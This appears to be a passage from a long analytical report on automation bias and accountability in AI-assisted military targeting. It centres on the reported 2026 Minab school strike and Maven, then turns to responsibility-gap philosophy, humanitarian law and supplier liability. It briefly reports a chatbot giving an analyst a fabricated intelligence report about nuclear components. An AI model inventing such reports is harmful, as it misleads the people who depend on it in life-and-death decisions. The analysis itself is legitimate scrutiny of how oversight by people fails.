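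This is a different problem from an individual's automation bias. Suppose an officer knows that one name in ten on her list is wrong, but she has 20 seconds for each name and is not allowed to delay the strike to check the raw intelligence. Even if her trust matched the system's reliability exactly, she would still approve the wrong names because she could not tell which they were. Training her to be more sceptical would not help much. She needs more time, a shorter list or a second source, and only her superiors can provide them.

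Individual attitudes still matter. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. He may have been right, but a mechanism can be more trustworthy than a grieving soldier and still not be good enough.

No public source reports how often operators in any of these wars relied too heavily on AI recommendations. The 10% reported for Lavender and the 40% implied by Maven's 2024 accuracy figure are error rates for the software. If 100 of a system's 1,000 recommendations were wrong, its error rate would be 10% whether officers approved 95 of the wrong ones or five. To calculate over-reliance, a researcher would need to know which recommendations were wrong, which of the wrong ones officers accepted, and what information should have warned them.

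Military logs may contain some of this, but after a bomb destroys a building, often nobody establishes who was inside. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026) reports that the Pentagon often withholds from Congress even basic information about how effective and safe its AI is. It also questions whether the Pentagon itself has the data it needs to monitor these systems, because companies own many of them.

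## The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war on Iran, missiles destroyed a primary school in the southern town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Military investigators have reportedly examined how staff used the Maven Smart System before the strike, but the Pentagon has not published their findings. The public evidence comes from anonymous officials, satellite images, survivors and a United Nations inquiry, but it is the closest thing to an accident record for the targeting software now in use.

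### The strike and who carried it out

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school taught boys on the ground floor and girls upstairs, although many news reports call it a girls' school. Airwars (2026), which documents civilian deaths in war, collected survivors' accounts. One teacher, Fooziyeh Zakeri, was in the yard with her preschoolers at about 11:16 a.m. when a missile hit the school steps. Another missile hit the building less than a minute later. The school was already closing because the war had begun, but many parents said they had half an hour's notice or less.

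Airwars counts at least two missiles in the strike. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the strike, reports that three missiles hit the compound and that between 170 and 264 pupils were present.

On 7 March President Trump said that Iran had carried out the strike. The next day, according to ProPublica, the research group Bellingcat authenticated a video of a Tomahawk cruise missile striking next to the school. The United States is the only party to the war known to have Tomahawks. On 11 March The New York Times (2026) reported that a military investigation had preliminarily found that the United States was responsible and that outdated targeting data may have caused the mistake. In a Washington Post story published the same day and carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), a US official and a person familiar with the targeting confirmed that the early findings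 pointed to the US military.

Some Pentagon staff apparently knew within hours that the United States had hit the school. Torpey (2026) reports this in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, which summarises a Bloomberg investigation of 18 September. That investigation is the fullest account of the military's own review, and its sources included officials involved in the review. A US official told the Associated Press much the same, in a reconstruction that The Philadelphia Inquirer published on 2 July. If these officials are right, Trump blamed Iran a week after people in the Pentagon knew otherwise.

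### How many people died

Published death tolls run from 40 to about 180. Airwars gives its own count and lists several from Iranian officials and state media.

| Date in 2026 | Who gave the figure | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February | Iran's state broadcaster | 40 |
| 28 February | Governor of Minab | 51 pupils |
| 1 March | Education ministry | 149 pupils |
| Before 9 April | Iranian state media | 168 |
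| 9 April | Prosecutor of Minab County | 156 |
| 8 October | Airwars | At least 157 |

The first figures date from the hours after the strike, when the search of the rubble had barely begun. The count later fell from 168 to 156, probably because the dead were difficult to identify. An early count of remains could easily have included the same person twice. An Iranian parliamentary spokesman said that about 40% of the bodies could not be identified at first. Some parents recognised a child only by a sock or a pencil case, and many identifications required DNA tests.

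The prosecutor's count of 156 consists of 120 pupils (73 boys and 47 girls), 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month-old fetus. Airwars requires independent sources for each name on a government official's list, so its minimum count was once 152. It rose to 157 as more evidence appeared. Airwars counts 123 children aged 13 or younger among the dead.

Higher figures continued to appear after the prosecutor's revision. Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) gave about 180 on 19 May, and Klare wrote of more than 170 the same month. A total of 156 or 157 is best supported, because Iranian officials had no obvious motive to lower their own count and Airwars reached almost the same number by counting victims name by name.

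### A school on a military list

The school stood on the same block as a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's armed forces, and its building had once belonged to the base. Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* dates the conversion to between 2013 and 2016. Satellite images examined by Bloomberg suggest that the dividing walls and separate entrances were finished by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The school also had a website and appeared on Google Maps, but American databases continued to list the compound as a military site.

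An error like this can stay on a target list for years. A former senior defence official, quoted in the Reader Supported News article, said that specialised analysts designate a building as a target years in advance, under layers of oversight. Once the building is in the database, it might go unreviewed until commanders consider a strike. The check just before an attack may therefore be the only chance to notice that the building's use has changed.

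Bloomberg reported on 26 June that an analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 and recorded them in a tool that was not connected to the main intelligence database used for targeting. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, the Defense Intelligence Agency oversees both that database, known as MIDB, and MARS, the system meant to replace it. When Bloomberg asked about the flaws and the delayed replacement, a spokesperson pointed to the thorough analysis that assigned analysts conduct, but in this case the analyst's remarks never reached the people who planned the strike.

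If Maven had no access to the analyst's tool, it could not have flagged the contradiction between the two records. At most, it could have warned that the entry was old, or compared the entry with new images or a public map.

Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, published in March, argues that people reviewing the file with outdated information had little reason to doubt that the area was military unless they compared current satellite photographs with older ones. Military experts told Semafor it was unclear whether anyone had requested such a comparison. This is a fair defence of an officer who saw only the file, but a weaker defence of the organisation that gave it to her. Requiring a new image before any strike in a town would probably have revealed the playground.

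### The recheck that did not happen

Three sources told CNN that officials had received repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence before using it. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (8 July 2026) reports their claim that senior officers ignored these warnings and that this contributed directly to the strike. The reported warnings were about the age of the targeting intelligence and do not show that anyone told commanders about a school.

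Staff whose job was to prevent civilian deaths might have acted on such a warning, but few of them were left. Torpey reports that after the Pentagon cut these teams, fewer than 20 people did this work across the Defense Department, and US Central Command (CENTCOM) had one, down from ten. No member of these teams reviewed the Minab site before the missiles were launched. Working around the clock, CENTCOM's one remaining person would have had 86 seconds to check each target struck on the first day. Ten people would have had more than 14 minutes per target, long enough to look at a public map. Nobody can say whether a larger team would have looked at this building, but it would have had a realistic chance of doing so.

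Bloomberg's sources also blamed the pace, saying that striking more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours left less time for further confirmation. That explains why staff could not check everything on the day, but not why the entry had gone uncorrected for months and years. The United States and Israel chose when the war would start. If a basic check of a new image and a public map took ten minutes, 20 analysts could have checked 1,000 targets beforehand in a little over eight hours.

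Haste in an opening attack preserves surprise and helps hit missile launchers and commanders before they move, but planners could have held back strikes on buildings whose records were old. Buildings don't move, and the campaign continued long after the first day. By July, according to Axios reporting that O'Connor cites, Admiral Brad Cooper of CENTCOM was telling Washington that the list of targets in Iran "had been mostly exhausted".

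Because the weapon was a cruise missile, there was also no crew above the target who might have noticed parents arriving at the gate.

### What officials said about AI in March and in September

In March, officials mostly played down AI's role. In a New York Times article of 11 March, quoted by Klare, officials said new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and spoke of "human error in wartime". According to its headline, Semafor's sources also blamed people. In May, Klare called AI's role in the strike unclear, but summarised a preliminary CENTCOM assessment as finding that the school had ended up on "an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision".

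The September account has more detail. According to Torpey, officials told Bloomberg about three failures: bad intelligence, outdated satellite imagery and over-reliance on Maven. Staff entered the Minab site into Maven along with other candidates, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. Work on target lists that once took hours took minutes. Some users expected Maven to flag stale records or contradictions in the intelligence, though it is unclear why.

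The two accounts conflict less than they appear to in the headlines. "Human error" includes over-reliance on software, and the September sources did not claim that Maven malfunctioned. It is still disputed whether the software changed how staff behaved, or whether they would have struck the same building if they had been using a spreadsheet instead.

Bloomberg's later account deserves more weight on that point. Michigan Public (2026) reported on 12 March that the formal investigation had only just opened and would take months, so the officials who spoke that week spoke before most of the interviews. Bloomberg's sources had taken part in the review, but they were anonymous and chose what to disclose. Officials might prefer to put some of the blame on a supplier's product, and the supplier would prefer to blame the data.

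On the reported facts, people classified the compound as military years before the strike, and Maven helped to narrow a long list of existing candidates to a short list for the first day. The phrase "AI-generated target list" can therefore mislead, because it suggests that software searched Iran and picked out a school. Torpey describes a separate incident with a different kind of error, in which a chatbot gave a special operations analyst a made-up report that a Chinese-flagged ship was carrying nuclear weapon components to Iran. An analyst can catch such an error by asking for the source. The Minab classification did have a source, so someone needed to ask how old it was.

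Retired General David Petraeus said on 23 October that he believed a human had made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). He is probably right, but this does not settle how much AI contributed, because automation bias affects decisions that people make.

### An alarm that did not exist

If Bloomberg's sources are right, the clearest form of automation bias here was an error of omission. Staff did not recheck the entry because they took the lack of an alert from Maven as a sign that the record was current. The case is unusual because Maven apparently had no alert for outdated records.

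The staff may have had good reason to trust Maven to combine data and match targets with weapons, and may then have extended that trust to a task Maven did not perform. Lee and See would call this poor functional specificity. A high accuracy score on the tasks Maven did perform would have made the mistake more likely.

People may also have made an error of commission, since they followed Maven's recommendation of the site. But the ranking may have been reasonable. If the building had still been an IRGC facility, it would have been a plausible first-day target, and an officer who questioned only its ranking would have found nothing wrong.

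Automation bias may also explain very little. Staff who had neither the time nor an order to recheck old entries would have approved this one whatever they believed about Maven. If a senior officer received the reported warnings and went ahead anyway, that officer was accepting a risk, a different failure from trusting a machine too much. Both failures could have happened in the same headquarters if an analyst several ranks below assumed that the software had dealt with the risk.

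### Records that would settle the question

The investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike, so some of the necessary testimony probably exists. It would be most useful to know where the staff got the idea that Maven flagged stale records. It might have come from a manual, a training course, a sales demonstration or a colleague. If it came from training material, whoever wrote that material is largely at fault.

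People questioned after a disaster may find it easier to say that they trusted the system than that they never looked at its output. Maven's logs would be a useful check on their testimony. Investigators would want to know who opened the Minab entry, for how long, which images they viewed, and whether the screen showed the date of the last review.

Even a complete log for one target could not show that Maven caused the lack of checking. Investigators would have to compare many targets. Suppose staff had opened a recent image for 60% of the targets they handled outside Maven, but only 10% of those they handled in it. If the two groups were similarly difficult and urgent, that would suggest the software had made staff less careful. If the figure were 10% in both groups, the pace of work or the habits of the headquarters would be a better explanation.

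The first day's other targets would help show whether staff were checking for outdated entries. If 30 targets had outdated entries and staff caught 29, Minab was a rare miss, but if they caught none, there was no working check. Assessing the warnings that CNN's sources described would require their dates, their wording and the names of those who received them. Engineers could also run the same version of Maven on the same candidates, changing only the age of the Minab entry. If the site's place on the list did not change, the age of the intelligence had no effect on the recommendation.

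### Palantir's denial and its new checks

According to Torpey, a Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company was not responsible for the data in the system or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software to be at fault. Two people familiar with Palantir's Pentagon contracts said that the government keeps primary responsibility for the quality of the information that goes into Maven.

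This may be a good answer about the contract, but it does not establish what Palantir's staff told users, or whether the company knew that some users expected warnings the system did not give. Palantir was closely tied to the military, since several former senior officers now work for it, some with high-level clearances at CENTCOM's headquarters in Tampa.

After the strike, Palantir added features that, according to a person familiar with the work, "re-review underlying intelligence to identify factors that would disqualify a target" and flag inaccuracies that human reviewers may have missed. The features have reportedly caught some anomalies. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that CENTCOM has also tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence.

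Adding a check afterwards suggests that such a check was feasible, though it does not prove that the earlier product was defective. It also raises the question of why nobody had asked for one. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that armed forces seldom request AI features designed to protect civilians, so suppliers seldom provide them. By November the company was itself promoting civilian protection, a focus that TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) describes as preparation for a divided Washington.

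The new checks could catch some stale records, but they could also give staff more reason to stop looking for errors themselves. Nobody has published how many outdated entries the checks miss. Users cannot know how far to rely on them until someone plants known errors in a target list and counts how many get through. The checks would still miss a school that appears only in an unconnected tool, unless they also search public sources. The Decoder mentions one such proposal, an automatic comparison with services like Google Maps that would pass anomalies to a person.

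Lewis was more concerned about what happens after a strike. In his experience, civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that copies existing procedures can make the same errors faster. A military that does not assess the results of its strikes cannot tell whether its tools are helping. The cuts left fewer people to make these assessments as well.

### The UN mission's finding

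On 17 September the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran reported on the strikes on the school and a sports facility. According to Geo News' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026), the mission had reasonable grounds to believe that the United States was responsible for both strikes and that both were war crimes. The crime it identified in the school strike was launching an indiscriminate attack that killed or injured civilians or damaged civilian property.

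In the passages Torpey quotes, the mission found that the United States "directed the strikes at the building of the school" while aware of a substantial risk that it was a civilian object, and that it acted recklessly about that possibility. This is consistent with Bloomberg's account, in which the missiles hit the building planners had chosen, but the planners were wrong about what it was. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, an article for the campaigning site Antiwar.com, writes that the mission found the United States had "intentionally targeted a school building" and rejected the idea that a strike on the neighbouring base had hit it by accident. Readers could easily take this to mean that commanders knew they were attacking a school, which is a stronger finding than the one Torpey quotes.

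The two accounts are harder to reconcile on what people knew. The mission concluded that the failure to verify the target "went beyond mere negligence". An analyst who expected Maven to flag old records may have been careless, but she did not think she was taking a substantial risk. Someone who had been sent repeated warnings about old intelligence is much harder to excuse. Over-reliance on Maven could therefore partly excuse some of the people involved without excusing their superiors.

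"Reasonable grounds to believe" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply, and the mission cannot punish anyone. The Jerusalem Post's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports that the mission also accused the Iranian government of crimes against humanity, so it would be difficult to dismiss the mission as friendly to Tehran. The Defense Department declined to comment on the report. A senior administration official told Bloomberg that the United States "does not target civilians", which does not address the mission's complaint about verification.

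### Nine months without a published report

More than 120 House Democrats wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in March to ask what role Maven and other AI tools had played in identifying the site. The Pentagon has not answered publicly, citing its investigation. On 19 May Cooper told lawmakers that the investigation was "coming to an end". One of them complained of "endless stalling" and said 80 days had passed without the United States taking responsibility.

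The investigation's independence is also uncertain. According to Egypt Independent, the Pentagon assigned it to a general from outside CENTCOM but has not named them. Lawmakers have said that the general submitted a first draft in April and that CENTCOM has held it since. If so, the command under investigation has controlled when anyone else can read the draft.

*Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, in The Jerusalem Post, cites a CNN report that the US military had also delayed an intelligence review tied to the strike. Intelligence officers had reason to be cautious about reviewing strikes without a clear request. Egypt Independent reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency had earlier assessed attacks on nuclear sites on its own initiative. When the press presented that analysis as undermining Trump's account of the attacks, Hegseth and the White House were angry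 with the agency's leaders, and its director, General Jeffrey Kruse, later lost his job.

Airwars notes that by June the United States had said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on an IRGC base. Trump later told Fox News he doubted that anyone would "ever be able to say what happened there". By September, officials had told Bloomberg that the full report had been nearly complete for months. On 26 November, almost nine months after the strike, O'Connor wrote that the Pentagon had still not released it. By comparison, the United States published its investigation into the Vincennes's shootdown of Flight 655 within six months.

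No published account up to that date names anyone whom the United States has disciplined, dismissed or charged over Minab. PressTV's *Iran says lawsuits filed in US, four European countries over US attack* (2026), from Iranian state media, reported on 22 November that the government had submitted evidence to courts in the United States and four European countries. The claim needs confirmation from the courts, because Iran is a party to the war and submitting evidence does not mean that a court has accepted a case. A congressional committee with subpoena power might get further than the House Democrats, who could only ask for answers in March, because it could demand the report, the logs and the warnings.

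## Who is responsible when an AI-supported decision is wrong

Nobody has publicly faced consequences for the Minab school strike. The people at fault may have escaped blame so far, or perhaps no single person did anything bad enough to deserve much blame. If the second explanation is right, even an army with honest investigators would struggle to assign blame the next time. Since 2004, philosophers have debated whether learning machines can cause harm for which nobody is to blame. Lawyers have a similar problem, since most war crimes charges depend on what a particular person intended or knew.

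### Machines that nobody fully controls

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) starts from the ordinary idea that we hold people responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, meaning that they knew the relevant facts and could choose freely among different actions. For most machines, the operating manual marks where control passes from the maker to the user. Someone who burns down a house with a normal candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

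A machine that keeps learning after delivery disrupts this arrangement. Matthias imagines a Mars vehicle that learns from its own camera which ground is easy to cross, and then drives into a hole. The operator did not command it to go there. The programmer wrote a sound learning method and could not have known what the vehicle would learn on Mars. Matthias concludes that nobody had enough control to be responsible.

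*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) applies a similar argument to weapons. In its example, an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms. Sparrow considers blaming the programmers, the commanding officer and the machine itself, and rejects all three. He concedes that an army could insist on blaming the officer, but officers would then sometimes answer for actions "over which they had no control" (quoted in Danaher, 2017, *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*). Sparrow holds that a just war requires someone to answer for each death, partly because grieving relatives have a right to know who was responsible and why. He therefore considers using such weapons unethical.

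The argument for a responsibility gap depends on a machine that acts for its own reasons, which a program does not do when it labels a warehouse "probable munitions store" and leaves an officer to decide how to respond. Salatino (2026), of Belgium's Royal Military Academy, notes that some scholars consider the gap insurmountable while others deny that it exists. For decision support systems, the dispute is about how much the officer's approval affects who is responsible.

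### When a person approves each decision

Sparrow accepts that human approval avoids the problem "in the short-to-medium term", but expects armies to drop it as the pace of battle increases. Matthias doubts that checking can work at all. He discusses, for example, a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. An expert could verify each diagnosis, but if one were available, nobody would need the program. Armies likewise buy targeting software partly because their analysts cannot review all the data.

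Matthias's objection concerns a shortage of experts, but an army can partly control its shortage of reviewers by hiring more or approving fewer targets. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) argues that any accountability gap created by AI comes from "deliberate or negligent institutional choice", and that the real danger is officers treating a machine's output as "moral insulation". This is mostly right for target vetting. A reviewer who could see the date of an image and refuse the target had the knowledge and choice that Matthias requires. If she lacked either, it was usually because someone above her had set the pace of work or bought the screen she used, and that person had control.

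In 2016 the program AlphaGo played a move in the board game Go that, by its own estimate, a human would choose one time in 10,000. Experts thought it a mistake, but it proved decisive. In *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*, Simpson expects military software to recommend plans with the same "unpredictable brilliance". A commander who rejects such a plan can defend her decision by citing accepted doctrine, but may lose a great advantage. If she follows it and people die, Simpson argues, there can be a "blameworthiness gap" even though a human approved the plan.

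The commander's position is less strange than the comparison with Go suggests. A later version of AlphaGo played itself 4.9 million times, and every game had a winner, so its developers had excellent evidence that its odd moves worked. No army has a comparable record for its planning software. A commander who risks lives on a plan she cannot understand, from a system without such a record, can be held responsible for taking that risk even if she could not foresee how the plan would fail. If the system did have that record, following the plan might be reasonable, and she would deserve no more blame than any officer whose sound decision turned out badly. Responsibility is easier to assign when a target is outdated, because people can check the date on a photograph without understanding the machine's reasoning.

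The disagreement arises partly because "responsibility" has several meanings. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility, the duty to prevent harm. A commander who took a reasonable risk may not be culpable, but the public can still demand an explanation, and someone has to keep the error from happening again.

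### Too many people to answer

In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke replies to Sparrow that the military chain of command already distributes responsibility. A general who never sees a particular target is still responsible for the orders and limits under which others choose it. But this describes what armies are supposed to do. Commanders can also shift blame to their subordinates, or it can be unclear which of two headquarters is responsible.

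Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that AI creates an abundance of responsible people rather than a gap in responsibility. He begins with a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over a child. We would think badly of the driver if he shrugged and called it bad luck. He owes the family an explanation, even if it is only that he did his best and failed. Kiener calls this obligation "strict moral answerability" and applies it to anyone who caused a harm and had a duty to guard against it. If an automated lorry killed the child, the engineers, testers, compliance officers, interface designers and user might all have to answer for the death.

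This meets Sparrow's concern for the relatives, because they would have many people to question. But accountability also means bearing consequences, and Kiener's driver can escape blame by showing that he took care. A dozen people might each truthfully give the relatives an answer that clears them of blame. The tester might say that he tested everything in the contract, the analyst that she had only two minutes, and the buyer that he chose the approved product. The relatives may learn very little unless somebody has a duty to explain how these answers fit together.

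### Blaming the nearest operator

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines accidents in which the person nearest the controls took most of the blame. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, which turned a small accident into a partial meltdown. But the control room did not directly show the level of cooling water in the steam generators, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which misled them. Managers had also ignored repeated trouble with the filters that started the accident. Within two weeks, a Los Angeles Times headline attributed the accident primarily to "human error".

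Elish also discusses the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She was partly at fault, because she had been looking away from the road. An operator in a moral crumple zone may deserve some blame and still take much of the blame that belongs to other people.

Earlier military accidents fit Elish's pattern poorly. The Navy punished nobody aboard the Vincennes, and the published accounts of the Patriot shootdowns mention no punishment either. Armed forces that investigate themselves may be more inclined to excuse everyone, including the operator. The American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, which Just Security links to an outdated map, comes closer to the pattern. The CIA dismissed one mid-level officer, but it also reprimanded six managers.

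Experiments on how people assign blame give the idea some support. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad et al., 2020) described fatal accidents in which a person and a machine shared control of a car. If only one had made an error, people blamed whichever had erred more. If both had, people blamed the machine less. An outdated target resembles the second situation, because the tool gives no warning and the reviewer does not check. But *Political accountability and autonomous weapons* (Walsh, 2015) found that people still held political and military leaders responsible when autonomous weapons were used, and also blamed designers and programmers. Both experiments measured how members of the public reacted to short imaginary cases. A board of inquiry with weeks of evidence might judge differently, and neither experiment involved a person approving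 a target that software had proposed.

### Two minutes on an outdated file

Suppose a Canadian colonel commands the headquarters in the warehouse example and has told reviewers to clear 30 files an hour. The supplier's trainer has told them that the tool keeps target data current. In June an analyst warns the major in charge of targeting that many files for the town are old. In September a Canadian captain vets the file and spends her two minutes on the coordinates and the description. The newest photograph dates from March, but the date appears on a second screen that she does not open. The tool cannot check the age of images, so it raises no flag, and she approves the target. The next day a missile kills nine of the wholesaler's packers.

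Several people could have prevented this, some with very little effort. The designer could have put the date beside the approval button. The agency that owned the data could have marked the file for review when the armed group left town. The buyer could have tested the tool by planting old files in it. The captain could have opened the second screen, and the major could have suspended the town's files in June. The colonel could have exempted buildings from the quota, since a warehouse doesn't move and the decision could have waited.

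If the captain and the major could each have stopped the strike, the major's failure to do so does not reduce the captain's responsibility. But suppose she is one of 20 reviewers who work at the same pace and never open the second screen, and the outdated file reaches her by chance. Any of the other 19 would have approved it too, whereas a lower quota or a visible date would probably have saved the packers. The captain is still at fault for approving the file without checking it. Her 19 colleagues are equally careless, but nobody will investigate them. Punishing only her would leave the next outdated file just as likely to get through.

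### Which treaties bind Canada and the United States

The law that governs the conduct of war is called international humanitarian law. Its main treaties do not bind the two allies equally.

| Treaty | Canada | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva Conventions (1949), which protect the wounded, prisoners and civilians | Party | Party |
| Additional Protocol I (1977), which sets detailed rules for attacks | Ratified in 1990 | Signed but never ratified |
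| Rome Statute (1998), which created the International Criminal Court | Ratified in 2000 | Signed but never ratified |

The difference matters less for the rules of attack than the table suggests. Much of Protocol I also reflects customary law, which binds states because they generally follow it as law, and Just Security considers the Protocol's rules on precautions to be binding custom. The larger difference is that the International Criminal Court could try a Canadian officer if Canada were unwilling or unable to do so, but has no general authority over Americans. It can still claim jurisdiction over crimes committed on the territory of a member state.

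### Precautions and honest mistakes

Under Article 57 of Protocol I, anyone who plans or orders an attack must do everything feasible to check that the target is not civilian. When Canada ratified the Protocol, it stated that "feasible" means practically possible given all the circumstances at the time, including military ones. Just Security argues that target data must at least be reasonably current, especially for a fixed building that the attacker can easily observe.

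In the warehouse case, the families would have to show that a better check was practical, and they probably could. Opening the second screen would have taken seconds, and the headquarters had six months to order a new image. The coalition might reply that the pace of operations left only two minutes per file, but its own colonel had set that pace. A claim that the captain personally broke the rule is weaker, because she only vetted the file and someone else decided to attack.

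Drawing on reports about Israel's systems, Dorsey and Bo (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* that armed forces wrongly regard decision-support tools as harmless aids, although the tools help to identify, select and nominate targets. The speed of the process, errors in the system and the user's biases can combine to weaken human checks. If Dorsey and Bo are right, the duty to take precautions also applies before the captain's two minutes, to choosing the tool and setting the pace. *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL* (2025) explains that the same intelligence analysis informs the decision that a target is military, the judgment of proportionality and the choice of precautions. One old photograph can therefore cause errors in all three.

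Software can also make the duty more demanding. The ICRC reports the argument that decision support systems could help armed forces comply with the law by analysing more information faster. If a tool can compare every target with a public map in a few seconds, a headquarters can hardly claim that doing so was not feasible.

The coalition could also plead an honest mistake. Just Security treats the ban on attacking civilian objects as objective, so a sincere but negligent belief does not make a strike lawful. The more lenient American view accepts a reasonable belief held in good faith. The captain's belief was sincere, but whether it was reasonable depends on what she had been told about the tool. The trainer's assurance helps her but not the major, who had received a contradictory warning.

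### War crimes and command responsibility

Breaking the rule on precautions does not in itself make anyone a war criminal. The Rome Statute makes it a crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilian objects, and it generally requires intent and knowledge. A mistake of fact, even a careless one, is a defence if it means the accused lacked that intent. The captain thought she was approving an attack on a rocket store, so such a charge would almost certainly fail.

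Recklessness is more contested. Just Security argues that even gross negligence falls short of the Rome Statute's standard, while Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) states that reckless violations can be war crimes. They rely on different law. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as sufficient for some attacks on civilians under customary law, but the Rome Statute's general rule is stricter. This dispute also affects the UN mission's finding of recklessness over Minab. A reckless person knows of a risk and accepts it, so a prosecutor would have to show what each officer knew. The captain never considered that the file might be old. The June warning puts the major at greater legal risk, but he could say that he took it for a complaint about paperwork. That defence would be much harder to believe if the warning had named the warehouse.

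Command responsibility covers commanders who fail to prevent or punish crimes by their subordinates. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander can be liable if he knew of the crimes or, in the circumstances, should have known. Just Security describes the test as knowing of the violation or consciously disregarding clear information about it, but in Article 28 conscious disregard is part of the test for civilian superiors.

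The colonel would probably not be liable even under this lower standard. A commander can be liable in this way only if a subordinate committed a crime, and the captain did not. A prosecutor would instead have to prove that the colonel was himself reckless in setting the quota. A quota of 30 files an hour is poor evidence of that, unless someone had told him that reviewers at that pace were missing outdated targets.

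### How Canadian law would apply

The Crimes Against Humanity and War Crimes Act (2000) lets Canada prosecute its own soldiers for war crimes committed abroad, with the consent of the Attorney General or the deputy. The Act defines war crimes by both treaties and customary law, so a court might have to decide whether recklessness is enough. To convict a commander, prosecutors must prove that the commander knew of the crime or was "criminally negligent in failing to know", which is harder to prove than the Rome Statute's "should have known".

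A charge of neglecting a duty is more realistic. Section 124 of the National Defence Act makes it an offence to perform a military duty negligently, and the Act applies to Canadian soldiers abroad. The prosecution would have to prove that the captain had a specific duty and fell well below the standard of a reasonable officer in her position, but not that she meant to hit civilians. In *Brocklebank* (1996), a case that arose from the killing of a Somali teenager in Canadian custody, the Court Martial Appeal Court held that such a duty must come from a statute, regulation, order or official rule, not just a general expectation of good soldiering.

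Under that requirement, the captain would have broken a clear duty if a standing order had told reviewers to reject any building without an image from the past week. Without such an order, she could answer that she followed her instructions exactly, including the one to clear 30 files an hour. An armed force that leaves the checks vague therefore protects its officers from prosecution and exposes civilians to greater risk. The major might be easier to charge if his written duties included keeping the target files up to date.

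American military law has a similar offence, dereliction of duty, under Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice. Just Security considers it the most realistic basis for a prosecution over Minab. Prosecutors would have to prove that the accused had a duty, knew or should have known about it, and wilfully or negligently failed to perform it. The offence applies only to people subject to military law, so it would not normally cover a civilian intelligence analyst or a company's trainer. Just Security also points out that a legal adviser who reviews a file built on outdated intelligence would not discover the error. Prosecutors would then have trouble tying the failure to one person.

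### What the state owes

A state is responsible for the acts of its armed forces whether or not it can identify the guilty officer. The families would have to prove that the strike broke international law and that the people who carried it out acted for the state, but not what the captain had in mind. Article 91 of Protocol I makes a state liable for compensation where appropriate, and Human Rights Watch describes a wider duty of full reparation, including rehabilitation.

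Legally, this is probably the strongest claim in the warehouse case, but the families may have nowhere to bring it. The International Court of Justice hears only disputes between states that have accepted its authority. In a Canadian court, the government could rely on a statute that shields it from liability for acts done in the defence of Canada. A coalition creates another obstacle. If a Canadian vetted the target, an American aircraft fired the missile and a third country supplied the old photograph, each government can blame the others, and the records that would settle the matter are secret.

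Hathaway and Squires (2026), in *War Hazards Compensation for Civilians*, observe that states owe civilians nothing under international law for harm from lawful attacks, and often pay nothing for unlawful ones. According to *Compensation for civilian casualties in armed conflicts and theory of liability*, the American compensation scheme allows claims without proof of negligence but excludes harm from combat activities. A family could therefore get compensation more easily for a traffic accident with an army lorry than for a missile strike.

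### What the supplier owes

To sue the supplier for negligence, the families would have to show that it could have foreseen the harm and that its failure caused the deaths. The legal research site Rethinking SLIC explains that foreseeability is a serious barrier for weapons that learn, because a programmer cannot predict everything they might learn. The missing age check is a much easier case, since anyone who builds a targeting tool can foresee that buildings change hands. Causation would be harder to prove, because the supplier would argue that a captain with two minutes might have clicked past a warning too, and the families would need the tool's logs to answer that.

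An American court would probably dismiss the case before then. After the Vincennes shot down Flight 655, relatives sued the US government and companies that had helped to build Aegis. A federal appeals court rejected the claims in 1992, largely because American law bars suits over the military's combat activities in wartime. A 1988 Supreme Court decision also protects a supplier that builds equipment to precise specifications approved by the government. The supplier loses that protection if it failed to warn the government of a danger that it knew about and the government did not. If a court ever heard the claim, a trainer's promise that the tool kept its data current could therefore seriously weaken the supplier's defense if the company knew that the promise was false.

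The supplier is harder to excuse on moral grounds. Although it may not own the data and did not choose the target, it knows better than anyone what its software does not check, and it can find out what users believe about the software. If it learns that reviewers expect warnings the tool cannot give, it has a duty to correct them, whatever the terms of its contract.

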